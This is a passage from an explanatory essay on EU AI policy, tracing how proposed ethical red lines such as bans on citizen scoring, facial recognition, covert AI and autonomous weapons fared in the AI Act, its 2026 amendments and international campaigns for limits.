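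Industry argued that high ethical standards might drive research, investors and scientists to countries with lower ones, and in 2021 Metzinger called this a good argument. His answer in 2019 had been that the Guidelines should lead to a global agreement that included China and the United States. Applying the framework to all AI used in Europe would partly answer the argument without such an agreement. Smuha reports that people who commented on the draft wanted this, wherever the AI's makers were based, as EU data protection law already does for personal data. If Europe banned citizen scoring on those terms, a company that moved from Berlin to Texas still could not sell a scoring system to a European city. It could develop one in Texas, so the argument keeps some force for research.

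### Ethics or enforceable rights

The digital rights organisation Access Now also had a member in the group, Fanny Hidvegi, and shared Metzinger's view that industry had too much influence there. But Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, which Hidvegi wrote with Daniel Leufer, focuses on a different danger, that of too much ethics. People can write off the violation of an ethical principle as collateral damage, they argued, whereas human rights come with courts, established standards and means of enforcement. They wanted developers to satisfy every legal and human rights requirement before turning to open-ended ethical reflection. In 2018 Wagner had made a related complaint that an earlier set of EU principles, on which the group was to build, mixed fundamental rights such as human dignity with unrelated goals such as sustainability, and left out freedom of assembly.

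Enforcement is an advantage, but Access Now overstated it when it wrote that human rights command adherence "in all circumstances". Most rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, allow lawful and proportionate restrictions. A court judging a citizen-scoring scheme could therefore end up weighing its benefits against its harms. Someone still has to specify which uses are forbidden, so Access Now urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines.

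In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) argues that the backlash against ethics washing has also gone wrong. She uses the term "ethics bashing" for reducing moral philosophy to ethics boards, self-regulation and public relations. People who do this see philosophy as a façade, a rival to political organising, or an ivory-tower exercise with no practical use. Bietti wants them to see it as a way of questioning any practice or policy, including self-regulation.

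Metzinger complained that the group had removed the ethical substance, and he wanted more professional ethicists, so he is not guilty of ethics bashing. But a reader who remembers only his slogan, "ethics washing", may wrongly conclude that lawyers should have done the work alone. A law against citizen scoring needs a reason why scoring a person's general conduct is wrong when marking a school exam is not. The December draft contrasted scores of a person's moral character with school marks, and justifying that contrast is as much a philosopher's job as a lawyer's.

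## What became of each red line in European law

The High-Level Expert Group on AI left a ban on the mass scoring of individuals out of the Guidelines, but called for one eleven weeks after publishing them, in its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Legislators adopted a version of that ban five years later, in the AI Act. They also restricted facial recognition and required AI systems to be identified as AI, but they left autonomous weapons out of the law.

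### From advice to legislation

The group was firmer on scoring than on anything else Metzinger and Bergmann had listed. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, which Virginia Dignum co-founded, puts the scoring ban first and uses weaker verbs for the rest. Governments should "refrain from" mass surveillance and "monitor and restrict" the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The group wrote that a pervasive surveillance system "would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", according to VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). This gives governments little guidance on where to stop. On weapons, the group invited scientists to debate a possible moratorium on offensive systems, according to *Will the EU face AI’s ethical, legal and political challenges?* by COMECE, the Catholic bishops' organisation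 in Brussels. For covert AI, it wanted "mandatory self-identification", meaning that whoever deploys a system must disclose that it is not human (quoted in JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance*, 2019).

The group could therefore argue that bans had always belonged in its second document. That defence is fair for citizen scoring but poor for the other items, because the group also recommended "defining red lines" in dialogue with stakeholders, although two of its own members had drawn up a list the year before. In *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, which published the piece, complained that the text lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". It is also unclear from the piece whether the proposed ban would reach insurers, lenders and social media platforms.

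The Commission published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document about possible legislation, on 19 February 2020. Two months later, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote that the Commission had ignored most of the group's detailed proposals. It hadn't waited for the group's final results or sent members a copy of the White Paper, so they read about it in the press.

The two philosophers were less harsh about the idea of trustworthy AI than Metzinger had been alone. He had called it "conceptual nonsense" in 2019, but together they wrote that it had "fundamental conceptual problems" and found the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". They thought the best proposal was to make companies prove that an AI system met the rules before selling it in Europe, wherever the company was based. They objected mainly that this would apply only in high-risk sectors. They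 called the distinction a possible Trojan horse because companies could bring in anything that nobody had labelled high-risk.

In 2021 the Commission proposed a law that sorted AI uses by risk, with bans for unacceptable risks, strict duties for high risks and lighter ones for limited risks. Legislators kept that structure in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. They attached the strict duties to particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications, which partly addresses the objection about sectors. They also drew on the 2019 Guidelines, which Metzinger had feared would delay such a law. In recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they cited the Guidelines and listed the seven requirements as non-binding principles.

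### Citizen scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Three conditions must hold together, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which follows the Commission's guidance:

1. Someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known or inferred personal characteristics.
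3. The score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Either is enough.

The ban covers public authorities and private firms, whether they supply a system or use it. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting for them, so the ban became broader during the negotiations.

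Suppose a city buys AI software that turns residents' parking fines, overdue library books and neighbours' complaints into a score, updated every month. The benefits office then investigates the people with the lowest scores for fraud. The first condition holds because the city is using an AI system. The second holds because the software rates people's behaviour over time, and Freshfields notes that the result can be a number, a ranking or a label. The third holds because an investigation is unfavourable treatment and overdue library books have nothing to do with benefit claims, so the scheme is illegal even if it reduces fraud.

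If the office instead scores claimants only on errors in their earlier claims, the data and the treatment belong to the same context, so the ban applies only if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. Asking for extra documents after three false claims would probably pass, while stopping someone's benefits over one late form might not. Deciding such cases again requires weighing reasons. Legislators wanted some room for this, as shown by the Act's recital on social scoring, which exempts lawful evaluation for a specific purpose.

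A city that gave every resident a general score and did nothing with it would not breach Article 5, though it might breach data protection law. The December draft would have ruled this out, because it said citizens should "never" be subject to systematic scoring by government. The Act is therefore narrower than the draft's wording, but much stricter than the text that replaced that wording.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. They are not binding, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far it can fine public bodies, so the city in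 the example might be penalised less than the firm that sold it the software.

### Facial recognition

Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out the automated identification of individuals by facial recognition. The Act bans one form of it, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless this is "strictly necessary" for one of a few listed purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in specified serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the member state must first have passed a law permitting it.

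Police therefore cannot scan every face in a railway station to catch pickpockets, but they can get permission to scan faces to find a kidnapped child. This is a strict rule with exceptions rather than a red line, and many people who dislike facial recognition would want the exception for the child.

The ban on police use covers only "real-time" identification, which leaves a larger gap. If police record the crowd and run the footage through the software the next day, the Act treats this as high-risk rather than forbidden. The ban also does not apply to a shop that recognises passers-by, which is instead subject to data protection law and, later, to the high-risk rules.

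Legislators did add related bans that go further. The European Commission's *AI Act* bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage to build recognition databases. The scraping ban has no exception for police, which makes it the closest provision in the Act to the original red line on identification.

### Covert AI systems

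Article 50 requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

This is a duty to disclose, so a company may still build a chatbot with a perfectly human voice. But the practical difference from a ban is small, because the objection to such a system was that it concealed being an AI, and that concealment is now illegal. The remaining differences are an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and a lower maximum fine than for the practices banned by Article 5.

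Industry tried to narrow this duty. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, draws on position papers that companies sent to member states in 2023. Microsoft wanted the transparency rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, to apply only to "image, audio and video", and Google wanted them to apply only to "deep fakes". Either change would have exempted text chatbots, but legislators kept chatbots in the rules.

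### Autonomous weapons

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover a targeting system for an armed drone, even if a human has little or no control over the strike.

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had noticed the same omission in the White Paper. They recalled that the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a binding international ban, and they asked whether the arms industry had intervened. They offered no evidence that it had. A more ordinary explanation is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which legislators gave as one reason for the exemption.

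Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund, bars the fund from paying for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. This is part of what Metzinger and Bergmann wanted when they put research on such weapons on their list, but member states can still pay for that research themselves.

A ban on use would have to come from an international treaty. In a joint appeal published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2026, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" with machines that target humans autonomously. They had first asked states for prohibitions three years earlier. States had since made progress in UN talks on what human control requires, but they had not begun to negotiate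 a treaty. Spoljaric and Guterres urged them to use the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to decide to start negotiations.

### AI beyond human understanding or control

The Act contains no version of Metzinger's red line against AI that people can no longer understand and control. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the results and allow a human to oversee them. A bank can still use a model that nobody fully understands if the system meets those requirements.

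The AI Act addresses long-term risks more than the group had reason to expect in 2019. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed legislators to regulate general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Recital 110 lists loss of control among the risks, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. Such models are close to the self-improving AI that the group had moved to a footnote. The Act does not address artificial consciousness, the concern nearest to Metzinger's own philosophy.

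These duties have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice spells them out. Industry influenced the code as well. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes workshops to which the Commission's AI Office invited model developers but not civil society groups, which got their own workshop only after the third draft. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that developers should not have to check every model for "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The third draft made considering this risk optional, while loss of control remained a risk that developers must consider under the final code. This gives some support to academics who worried in 2018 that speculative dangers would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing, although companies asked for the change.

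### The postponements

Metzinger had predicted that industry would use ethical debate to buy time. The first bans came nearly six years after his op-ed, but EU legislation is slow anyway. The General Data Protection Regulation began to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed it, while the AI Act's bans took less than four years.

Any delay caused by the ethics debate must have come mostly in the two years between the Guidelines and the 2021 proposal. Ursula von der Leyen missed her 100-day target for proposing a law by more than a year. But she published the White Paper within the 100 days, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh reported that many members of the group found it "too soon". The members' complaint that the Commission had not waited for their work makes it hard to argue that this work was holding up the Commission.

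The later lobbying fits his prediction better. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that in March 2023 members of Microsoft's ethics team had pressed for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. This is one politician's account, but it describes what Metzinger had warned of, a company's ethicists arguing against binding law. Industry also had far more access to the Commission. Of the 97 meetings its senior officials held on AI that year, 84 were with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. These meetings gave companies a chance to persuade officials, but they did not always succeed, as the chatbot rule shows.

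The clearest delay came from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and remote biometric identification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

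Legislators blamed slow preparations by national governments and late technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

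Industry has a majority on the committee that writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 members, 55 per cent of them from companies and consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. At least two also worked for Digitaleurope, the lobby that Ursula Pachl had accused of removing the red lines. The Commission replied that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety standards. None of this shows that companies slowed the work on purpose. The investigation found them pushing for light standards rather than for delay, and nobody had written European product standards for fundamental rights before.

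The delay therefore did not come from a debate about ethics, and it did not please everyone who wanted lighter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. She writes that Brussels only "bought (itself) more time", a phrase close to the one Metzinger had used about industry.

The Omnibus left the existing bans in place and added another. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Legislators had required regular reviews of Article 5 to keep its list of bans up to date, and this is the first addition.

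The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power to enforce the Act. The Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other cases, including social scoring by a city.

### The search for international limits

The best-known attempt at the global agreement Metzinger wanted began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, citing the treaties on biological weapons as a precedent (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

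The signatories included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the head of information security at Anthropic. Their support suggests that the industry is not united against red lines, though signing an appeal is a much smaller commitment for a company than accepting a ban. The appeal set a deadline but left governments to agree on the lines, which the expert group had failed to do.

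In July 2026, less than six months before that deadline, campaigners were still asking governments to commit to red lines. Global Partners Digital published *Drawing the Line* (2026) just before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The organisation saw broad agreement on several of the prohibitions it wanted, including bans on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance.
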